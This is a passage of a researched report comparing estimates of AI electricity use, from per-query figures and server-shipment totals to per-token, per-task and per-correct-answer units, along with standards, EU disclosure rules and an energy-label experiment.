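| Scenario | Energy per day | Steady power |
|---|---|---|
| Median × 1 billion | 0.31 GWh | 13 MW |
| Ordinary queries only | 0.73 GWh | 30 MW |
| Ordinary queries only, with efficiency gains | 0.33 GWh | 14 MW |
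| One query in ten is long | 1.7 GWh | 71 MW |
| One query in ten is long, with efficiency gains | 0.8 GWh | 33 MW |

If one query in ten is long, the mean rises to about 1.3 Wh, and the long queries use roughly 60 percent of the electricity. The median rises only slightly, because the other nine are unchanged. A company could therefore publish almost the same median two years in a row while its mean electricity use per query more than doubled.

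Oviedo and colleagues assumed that one in ten queries is long because long queries would then account for roughly half of all tokens, as they do in OpenRouter's data. Nobody outside the companies knows the share of long queries for a consumer chatbot.

The efficiency gains bring the total back to 0.8 GWh, slightly more than ordinary queries use without the gains. Oviedo and colleagues also estimate that 10 billion queries a day would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, which they call a manageable load. That estimate assumes that the efficiency gains have been achieved and that no queries are long. With one long query in ten and no gains, the same number of queries would use 6.2 TWh. They also warn that more efficient queries can encourage people to send more and longer ones, which could raise the total.

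### Totals from server shipments

The best-known totals don't come from counting queries. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) describes a model based on server shipments to data centres, with accelerator shipments as a key variable. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* attributes 155 TWh of that, an average of 17.7 gigawatts, to AI-focused data centres. Their consumption grew by 50 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

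De Vries used a similar approach in 2023, when he estimated from Nvidia's expected sales that AI servers could use 85 to 134 TWh a year by 2027. The IEA's figure for 2025 is already above that range. The two aren't strictly comparable, because de Vries counted one year's shipments from one company and left out cooling. But his estimate was much closer to the scale of later electricity use than any estimate made by multiplying chatbot queries could have been.

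Energy use per query can't be calculated from server shipments, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of the servers' work goes to queries. Dividing 155 TWh by 10 billion queries a day gives 42 Wh each, but that figure is correct only if the servers do nothing else. The total is also too large to settle the dispute over the ten-times claim, because both per-query estimates fit easily within it. Ten billion queries a day would use 10.6 TWh a year (7 percent of the total) at 2.9 Wh each, or 1.1 TWh (0.7 percent) at 0.3 Wh each.

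The totals are uncertain too. Ritchie's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), published by Our World in Data, compares the IEA's 485 TWh with S&P Global's estimate of about 788 TWh. The higher figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh. That leaves a difference of 100 to 150 TWh, nearly as much as the IEA's figure for all AI-focused data centres. S&P Global starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it. Neither organisation publishes its method in enough detail to explain the rest of the difference.

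### Where the other 98 percent might go

The IEA assumed a deliberately high average of 1 Wh per query, to allow for some reasoning and image requests. At that rate, ten billion queries a day, roughly the number of web searches worldwide, would use about 3.6 TWh a year. In 2024 the agency had estimated almost 10 TWh for a similar scenario, using the 2.9 Wh figure. Ritchie calculates that 3.6 TWh is only about 2 percent of the 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres.

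No company has published a breakdown of the other 98 percent, but published figures allow rough estimates of some possible contributors. In the table, the 3 Wh per image is based on the IEA's statement that a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text query. The 3 kWh a day is Hausfather's average from his Claude Code logs, and the figure of ten million users is invented.

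| Use | Assumptions | Steady power |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT images, November 2026 | 1.5 billion a week at 3 Wh | 27 MW |
| Training Grok 4, averaged over a year | 0.31 TWh | 35 MW |
| Text answers in place of all web searches | 10 billion a day at 1 Wh | 417 MW |
| Ten million heavy users of agents | 3 kWh a day each | 1,250 MW |
| All AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 155 TWh | 17,700 MW |

The first four rows add up to about a tenth of the last.

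Training a single model takes little of the total. The final training run for Grok 4, a large model from xAI, used 0.2 percent of the 155 TWh. But if that run was less than a quarter of the development work, as in Ostrovsky's figures for other companies, developing Grok 4 took more than 1.2 TWh. A dozen programmes of that size would use nearly a tenth of the total.

The IEA writes that the balance has shifted "decisively" from training to inference, and Our World in Data also thinks inference dominates. The evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. Our World in Data relies on a figure for Grok 4's final training run, which leaves out the experiments, and the IEA notes that companies have not disclosed how they divide their capacity among kinds of work.

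Images cannot account for the gap unless they use far more energy than these estimates suggest. Video might account for it, since a five-second clip can use 944 Wh, according to MIT Technology Review. At that rate, 25 million clips a day would need about a gigawatt of power, but Ritchie found no good data on how many clips people make.

Agents are a stronger candidate because each heavy user uses much more electricity than someone who only chats. Businesses can also run agents without anyone waiting for an answer, so the number of users doesn't limit agents' electricity use the way it limits chat's.

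Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation for the gap is AI built into other services, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising, content moderation, translation and office software. Search summaries probably explain little of it, since the IEA's sum already includes 1 Wh for every web search in the world. The other services may well explain the gap, but nobody has put energy figures on them.

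Idle machines are unlikely to explain much of the gap, which is a factor of more than 40. They account for 10 percent of the energy in Google's figure for a Gemini prompt, and Microsoft's whole allowance adds 31 percent. Servers that have shipped but aren't yet running could also make a total based on shipments too high.

### One person's use and the sector's demand

One person's ordinary chatbot questions use little electricity. Ritchie calculates that a hundred questions a day take about 30 Wh, which the average American uses in just over a minute when industry and commerce are included. Ostrovsky compares chat with household use alone. Using a higher figure of 0.6 Wh per message, he finds that an average American home would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its consumption by 1 percent.

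Heavy use of agents, by contrast, could be a noticeable share of a person's electricity use. Ritchie imagines someone who gives an agent 24 tasks a day at 100 Wh each, or 2.4 kWh in total. That is about 7 percent of the average American's electricity use and close to the estimate from Hausfather's logs. The 100 Wh is rough, because she doubled an IEA estimate of 50 Wh for the chips alone. The IEA based its estimate on AI Energy Score's tests, which run one request at a time and so overstate what a busy service would use.

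The sector's demand is large, and much larger in some places than in others. Our World in Data gives these shares of electricity consumption:

- Data centres use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI about 0.5 percent.
- In the United States, data centres use 5 percent, and AI-focused ones probably around 2 percent.
- Data centres use more than 20 percent in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

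Demand therefore affects local grids long before it is noticeable in world totals. The IEA reports that large customers in Texas, mainly data centres, had asked to connect 63 gigawatts of demand by December 2024 and more than 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Developers will not build all of these projects, and the IEA warns against using such requests as forecasts. But a grid operator has to plan for the megawatts needed at a particular site, and cannot get that number from a per-query figure.

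The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3 percent of the world's electricity, with AI-focused centres using nearly half of that. It estimates that data centres will account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030 in the United States, more than half in Japan and as much as a fifth in Malaysia. Ostrovsky projects a steeper rise for the United States, where AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue, not far below the 120 gigawatts that all of US industry averaged in 2025.

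Oviedo and colleagues are more sceptical of such projections because earlier ones were badly wrong. A 1999 forecast predicted that the internet would use half of the US grid's electricity by 2010, but data centres used about 2 percent that year. A 2015 forecast put data centres at 8,000 TWh a year by 2030, while Oviedo and colleagues cite newer estimates of 600 to 800 TWh. Those forecasts were wrong because they underestimated efficiency gains, which are also very fast in AI. But the IEA's projection of 950 TWh already assumes substantial gains, and it is above the range they cite.

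## Units that would say more

A prompt can use the same energy as a search or several thousand times as much, depending on which prompt and which search are compared. The table shows three estimates for a prompt as multiples of Google's 2009 search figure and of Vanderbauwhede's lower figure for the same search on newer servers.

| Prompt | Energy | Divided by 0.3 Wh | Divided by 0.0424 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
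| Short chat, 2025 | 0.3 Wh | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT request, early 2023 | 2.9 Wh | 10 | 68 |
| Prompt to a coding agent, 2026 | 150 Wh | 500 | 3,500 |

The 150 Wh figure is one heavy user's average, so few people's prompts come near the bottom row. But the short chat and the agent's job each count as one query, and a single ratio can't describe both.

### The case for a familiar comparison

Few people know how much a watt-hour is, so familiar comparisons can help. Willison quotes two that Altman gave for his figure of 0.34 Wh per query: an oven running for a little over a second, or an efficient light bulb for a couple of minutes. Readers can check both. A 10-watt bulb, for example, always uses about 0.34 Wh in two minutes. Epoch AI compared its estimate of 0.3 Wh with the average American home, which uses over 28,000 Wh a day, nearly 100,000 times as much.

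A Google search is a worse unit than a light bulb because its energy use has changed since 2009 and only Google can measure it. But it suits a question many people asked in 2023 about how much more electricity search engines would need if a language model answered every query. A fair comparison would use search and AI figures from the same year, count the same equipment for both, and include every search or prompt a person needs to finish the same job.

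Luccioni and colleagues cite similar requirements for claims that AI reduces emissions in L.1480, a standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). It requires a company to define what people would have done without the technology and account for the extra use it encourages. For chatbots, that would mean finding out how many prompts replace a search and how many are made in addition to one.

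### Six alternatives to the query

| Unit | What it fixes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Token, by type | Differences in length, and agents' repeated reading | Wordy answers, and the higher energy per token in long conversations |
| Request of stated length | Lets people compare services on the same work | Whether users send requests of that length |
| Completed task | Counts every model call a job needs | How hard the task was, and who judged it complete |
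| Correct answer | Counts failed attempts | The choice of test questions, and the work of spotting errors |
| Person per day | Adds up to a power demand | The gap between light and heavy users |
| Provider's yearly total | Includes training and idle machines | What the electricity was for |

### Energy per token

Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, propose the token as the standard unit for companies that report emissions from the AI services they buy. Most of them work at Watershed, a company that sells carbon-accounting software. They chose tokens because many customers already track them to control costs. They count the accelerators, the rest of the server, idle machines, data-centre overhead and the manufacture of hardware, with training as a separate line, and leave out only the user's own devices. Their formula for electricity is:

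electricity = (input tokens × input rate + output tokens × output rate) × PUE

The table compares their default rates, in watt-hours per million tokens, with the ones Couch used for his coding sessions.

| Source of the rates | New input | Cache reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bistline and colleagues, large cloud provider | 320 | no separate rate | 960 |
| Bistline and colleagues, unknown provider | 700 | no separate rate | 2,100 |
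| Couch | 390 | 39 | 1,950 |

The rates of 320 Wh per million input tokens and 960 Wh per million output tokens come from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt and two assumptions: that the prompt had about 500 tokens, and that an output token takes three times as much energy as an input token. The rates fit a prompt with 375 input tokens and 125 output tokens, each group using 0.12 Wh. Google did not publish a token count, and if the median prompt had 1,000 tokens, both rates would be half as high. Google's 0.24 Wh also includes cooling and other overhead, so multiplying by PUE counts that overhead twice, but this adds only about 10 percent.

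The missing rate for cache reads is a bigger problem. Bistline and colleagues note that customers can split the input term if a provider reports cached tokens, and for agents the split makes a large difference. Nearly all the tokens in the log that Hausfather published in The Climate Brink were cache reads. The formula gives about 1,130 kWh for his eight weeks if cache reads are counted at the full input rate, and about 160 kWh if they are counted at a tenth of that rate.

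Fixed rates have other limits. Bistline and colleagues acknowledge that each output token takes more energy as the conversation grows, so their formula tends to underestimate the energy used by long inputs and agents. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

Some tools, such as EcoLogits, count only output tokens. Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEALing the Gap* that EcoLogits would give the same estimate for an input of 100 tokens as for one of 100 billion. Their own tool, SEAL, estimates the energy for processing input and generating output separately, using token counts, model size, response times and an assumed GPU. Its average error was 5 to 7 percent for models within the size range of its training data, which ended at 111 billion parameters, and 25 to 32 percent for larger models, which include many current ones.

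### From tokens to a company's footprint

Bistline and colleagues estimate a company's emissions from AI using whichever data it has. The crudest method multiplies the company's AI spending by the average emissions per dollar of the data-processing industry. A better one uses token counts, and the best uses the provider's own figures. The researchers apply all three to a hypothetical firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, which buys 13.2 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens.

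| Method | Emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | With the provider's clean-energy purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 13.4 | not given |
| All tokens at one rate | 9.1 | not given |
| Separate rates for input and output, regional grid | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Provider's own figures | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The last two rows agree better than they should because both depend on Google's figure of 0.24 Wh. The bottom row uses it in place of the unnamed provider's figure, and the separate token rates are derived from it. Most of the remaining difference comes from the PUE. The third row's estimate of about 12,200 kWh a year assumes the American average of 1.45. With the 1.10 that Bistline and colleagues recommend for large cloud providers, it would be about 9,300 kWh.

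Training adds 1.8 tonnes to the third row, assuming the model serves 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Training would make up 83 percent of the total if the model served 10 trillion tokens, and 5 percent if it served a quadrillion. No provider of a leading model discloses its lifetime token count, which is a good reason to report training separately.

Bistline's *An open framework for AI emissions measurement* also estimates the same firm's emissions from a common benchmark that runs one request at a time. The result is 54 tonnes, at least 13 times the estimate from the most detailed method. A company that took its energy rate from the wrong kind of test would make a bigger error than one that relied only on its invoices.

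### Requests of a stated length

In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and sorted them by task and measurement boundary. To make them comparable, Bahi multiplied figures that count only accelerators by 1.72, the ratio from Google's paper, and server figures that exclude cooling by 1.13. The reference value for each task is the median of selected estimates.

| Task | Reference value | Range |
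|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16 to 0.99 Wh |
| Chat about a document of 10,000 tokens | 2.9 Wh | 2.5 to 6.0 Wh |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1 to 34 Wh |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3 to 944 Wh |
| One task for an agent | 150 Wh | 60 to 290 Wh |

Specifying the task and the kind of service removes much of the disagreement among estimates. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer differ by a factor of 100. The five for the default ChatGPT or Gemini model, or for a typical large service, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8. Bahi calls these five independent, but they are not fully independent because Epoch AI and Oviedo et al. used chip-power data from the same Azure experiments.

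The reasoning figure is much less reliable. Nine of the ten estimates behind it come from *How Hungry is AI?*, whose method gave 5 to 12 times as much energy for open models as calculations from server benchmarks did. Taking the median can't correct an error that nearly all the estimates share.

Adjusting the boundary also doesn't make a test equivalent to a real service. Bahi tried the adjustment on Google's two figures for the same prompts. Multiplying the narrower figure, 0.10 Wh, by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, but Google measured 0.24 Wh with the wider boundary. The results differ because the narrower figure came from busier machines in more efficient data centres.

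### Energy per completed task

Energy per completed task measures something closer to what people want from an AI system than energy per request of fixed length, and it includes every model call that a prompt triggers. Boettiger, on a website about AI's carbon footprint, cites a 2025 study in which two agent methods used 62 to 137 times as much energy per task as a single exchange.

The difficulty is that tasks differ so much in the electricity they use. Bistline and colleagues report a range of more than two orders of magnitude, from chat prompts to agents. The Climate Brink cites their white paper for a range of more than five orders of magnitude, from thousandths of a watt-hour to categorize a text to 50 to 500 Wh for an agent that makes 5 to 50 calls to a leading model. The ranges probably differ because the wider one starts with categorizing text and the narrower one with chat.

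Bistline and colleagues considered emissions per completed task as a future unit, but found no auditable way to measure the quality of the output. This is less of a problem for programming than for essays or advice, because automatic tests can check whether a repair works. A provider could publish the energy its agent uses per problem on a public set, such as the 500 software problems that Bai and colleagues used. It would also have to report the agent's failures, because an agent that gave up early would use less energy and appear more efficient.

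### Energy per correct answer

Dividing the energy per query by the share of correct answers gives the energy per correct answer, which includes the energy used on wrong answers. Leitch (2026) did this in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* for models that turn a written description into a diagram of causes and effects. The models ran on an Apple Mac Studio desktop computer.

| Model and software | Energy per query | Correct | Energy per correct answer |
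|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, MLX | 9.1 Wh | 53% | 17.3 Wh |
| DeepSeek V3.2, MLX | 10.3 Wh | 61% | 16.9 Wh |
| DeepSeek V3.2, llama.cpp | 8.3 Wh | 67% | 12.5 Wh |
| Kimi K2.5, llama.cpp | 5.9 Wh | 76% | 7.8 Wh |

With the MLX software, GLM-5 uses less energy per query than DeepSeek V3.2 but more per correct answer. This shows that the choice of unit can change which model looks more efficient, but it is weak evidence about the two models. GLM-5 would have matched DeepSeek's energy per correct answer with a score of 54 percent, and with the llama.cpp software, DeepSeek uses less energy than GLM-5 on both measures.

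Leitch also did not measure the computer's electricity use. The energy figures are response times multiplied by an assumed 140 watts, plus 2 percent for cooling, so GLM-5's 9.1 Wh adds no information beyond its 230-second response time.

The ranking also depends on the questions. In their best runs, GLM-5 passed six of eight tests that involved updating an existing diagram, and the MLX version of DeepSeek passed one. If those tests took as much energy as the average query, GLM-5 would use about 12 Wh per correct update and DeepSeek about 82 Wh. On tests of following strict formatting rules, DeepSeek passed 17 of 18 and GLM-5 passed 10. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would use 11 Wh per correct answer and GLM-5 16 Wh.

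Energy per correct answer tends to favour models that use less energy, even when the user needs a more accurate one. Joshi's *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* quotes a study in which the most accurate model, a reasoning model, got 84.9 percent of answers right but emitted three times as much CO2 as models of similar size that answered concisely. The reasoning model would emit less CO2 per correct answer only if the concise models got fewer than 28.3 percent right.

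The measure also assumes that someone notices the wrong answers and does so without effort. In medicine or accounting, an unnoticed error would matter far more than a few watt-hours. A provider would therefore need to publish accuracy alongside energy use. Masthan Ali and colleagues found in their review that researchers often don't consistently evaluate the two together.

### A person's day and a provider's year

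Bahi's rule is that if a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, their combined demand averages one gigawatt. The table applies it to the reference values.

| One person's day | Energy per person | Average power for a billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 short chats | 1.7 Wh | 0.07 GW |
| 20 short chats, 3 reasoning answers | 21 Wh | 0.9 GW |
| The same, plus a long document, 2 images and 1 agent task | 176 Wh | 7.3 GW |
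| 20 short chats, 10 agent tasks | 1,510 Wh | 63 GW |

In the third row, the single agent task uses 85 percent of the energy. A billion people working as described in the last row would need nearly as much power as the market researcher Gartner expects all the world's data centres to draw in 2026, so that many people can't be working that way yet.

Energy per person per day would be a good unit for comparing AI with a fridge or a car, but its average has the same weakness as the average query. If one person in a hundred has the heaviest day in the table and the others have the lightest, the average is about 17 Wh, and the heavy user accounts for 90 percent of the energy.

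A provider's yearly total avoids this problem, but it combines AI with everything else the company runs, and it depends on what is counted. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reports that emissions from Google's data-centre energy fell by 12 percent in 2024, while the company's overall emissions rose by 11 percent, largely because of its supply chain. A separate electricity total for AI services, with training and inference listed separately, would be much more useful to grid planners.

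### Standards and EU rules

Bistline and colleagues count more than a dozen working groups that say they are developing standards for AI emissions, but none of those standards is widely adopted. BSR's *Managing AI's Environmental Impacts* also calls the field fragmented, and advises companies to define the activity, set the boundary and improve the estimates over time.

AI Energy Score's ratings come from tests of one request at a time and leave out cooling. In 2025 the Green Software Foundation, an industry group, ratified a measure called SCI for AI, which extends the international standard ISO/IEC 21031:2024. The ISO standard adds the carbon from a program's electricity to a share of the carbon from making its hardware, then divides the sum by a unit of use. Whoever applies the ISO standard chooses the unit, so two companies can follow it and publish figures that aren't comparable.

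Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, reported in September 2026 that Etsy was the first corporate user of CLEER, the method for estimating the energy use of closed models.

The EU's AI Act has the strongest legal requirement of these schemes. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must document each model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computing used if they have not measured it. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Annex XI does not require figures for energy per token, query or task.

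Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules, but a company can comply fully without telling its users anything about energy.

### What happens when users see an energy label

The EU has put energy labels on household appliances since 1994. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) tested a similar label on AI models with 365 British participants recruited online. Each person chose between two invented models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Of these participants, 173 also saw an energy grade, F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one, while the other 192 saw only the stars.

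The label raised the share of people choosing the three-star model from 4.7 percent to 39.3 percent. The effect was stronger among people more concerned about the environment. According to The Climate Brink, small models use perhaps a fifth to a seventh as much energy per token as leading ones. If the three-star model used a fifth as much energy as the other, the change in choices would cut average energy use by about 29 percent.

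A label would probably have less effect in daily use. The participants' choices did not affect their own work, and without the label they had no reason to pick the model with fewer stars. Klesel and Messer also expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory.

Both models were the same one, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Even so, among the people who saw the label, those who chose the "efficient" model were less satisfied (median score 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people experience the poorer performance they expect. This is plausible, but the participants chose their own model, so the two groups may also have differed in how they tend to rate things.

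The experiment found no sign that people who picked the efficient model then used it more. They sent a median of 4.5 prompts, compared with 4 for the others. But the experiment was unlikely to detect a small difference.

The experiment involved no real loss of performance. Klesel and Messer illustrate the usual trade-off with two versions of GPT-3, the model family that preceded ChatGPT. The larger scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the smaller scored 25.9 percent. The pair is a poor guide to choosing a model today, because MMLU questions have four options and the smaller model did barely better than guessing.

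A letter grade also has to be based on a test. If the test runs one request at a time, the grades can rank models in the wrong order, as happened with Phi-3 Small and Phi-3 Mini, and a persuasive label would then steer people to the less efficient model.

### What a usable disclosure would state

Bistline and colleagues list the fields they would like providers to publish. The most important are the model, the energy and emissions per token, and the region where the servers are. They also ask for separate input and output rates, PUE, the measurement period and an expiry date, and suggest refreshing the data within two quarters. This would be much better than one number without a method, but the list has no field for the task, cache reads or the spread between small and large requests.

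The table adds those fields to an invented disclosure for one chatbot.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Task | Text prompts in the consumer app, without images or agents |
| Period | July to September 2026 |
| Boundary | Accelerators, hosts, idle machines, cooling; no training |
| Mean tokens per prompt | 1,000 new input, 5,000 cache reads, 500 output |
| Energy per million tokens | 300 Wh new input, 30 Wh cache reads, 900 Wh output |
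| Energy per prompt | Median 0.3 Wh, mean 0.9 Wh, 95th percentile 3.5 Wh |

Readers could check such figures against each other. The three kinds of token use 0.30, 0.15 and 0.45 Wh, which add up to the mean of 0.9 Wh. A grid planner could multiply that mean by the number of prompts, while a user with a short question could look at the median. Someone who uploads long reports could calculate their energy use from the token rates, allowing for the extra energy that long inputs take.

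Published estimates already include some of this. Of the 134 in Bahi's database, 98 give token counts and 103 give some kind of range. Their boundaries are less consistent. Only one estimate counts idle machines in full, and five give no boundary. Bahi found no measurements from any provider for agents or video on its own leading closed models, and a typical figure would be most misleading for those two uses.

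A provider can't meter a single prompt, but it can estimate each prompt's energy use by multiplying its tokens by per-token rates measured for the whole service. These estimates would give an approximate distribution. Joshi complains that Google mentioned the skew in its data without giving its direction, which two or three percentiles would have shown.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their traffic, batch sizes and hardware secret. Percentiles and rates per token reveal much less about these than raw logs would, and a provider could publish them without saying how many users or prompts it has.
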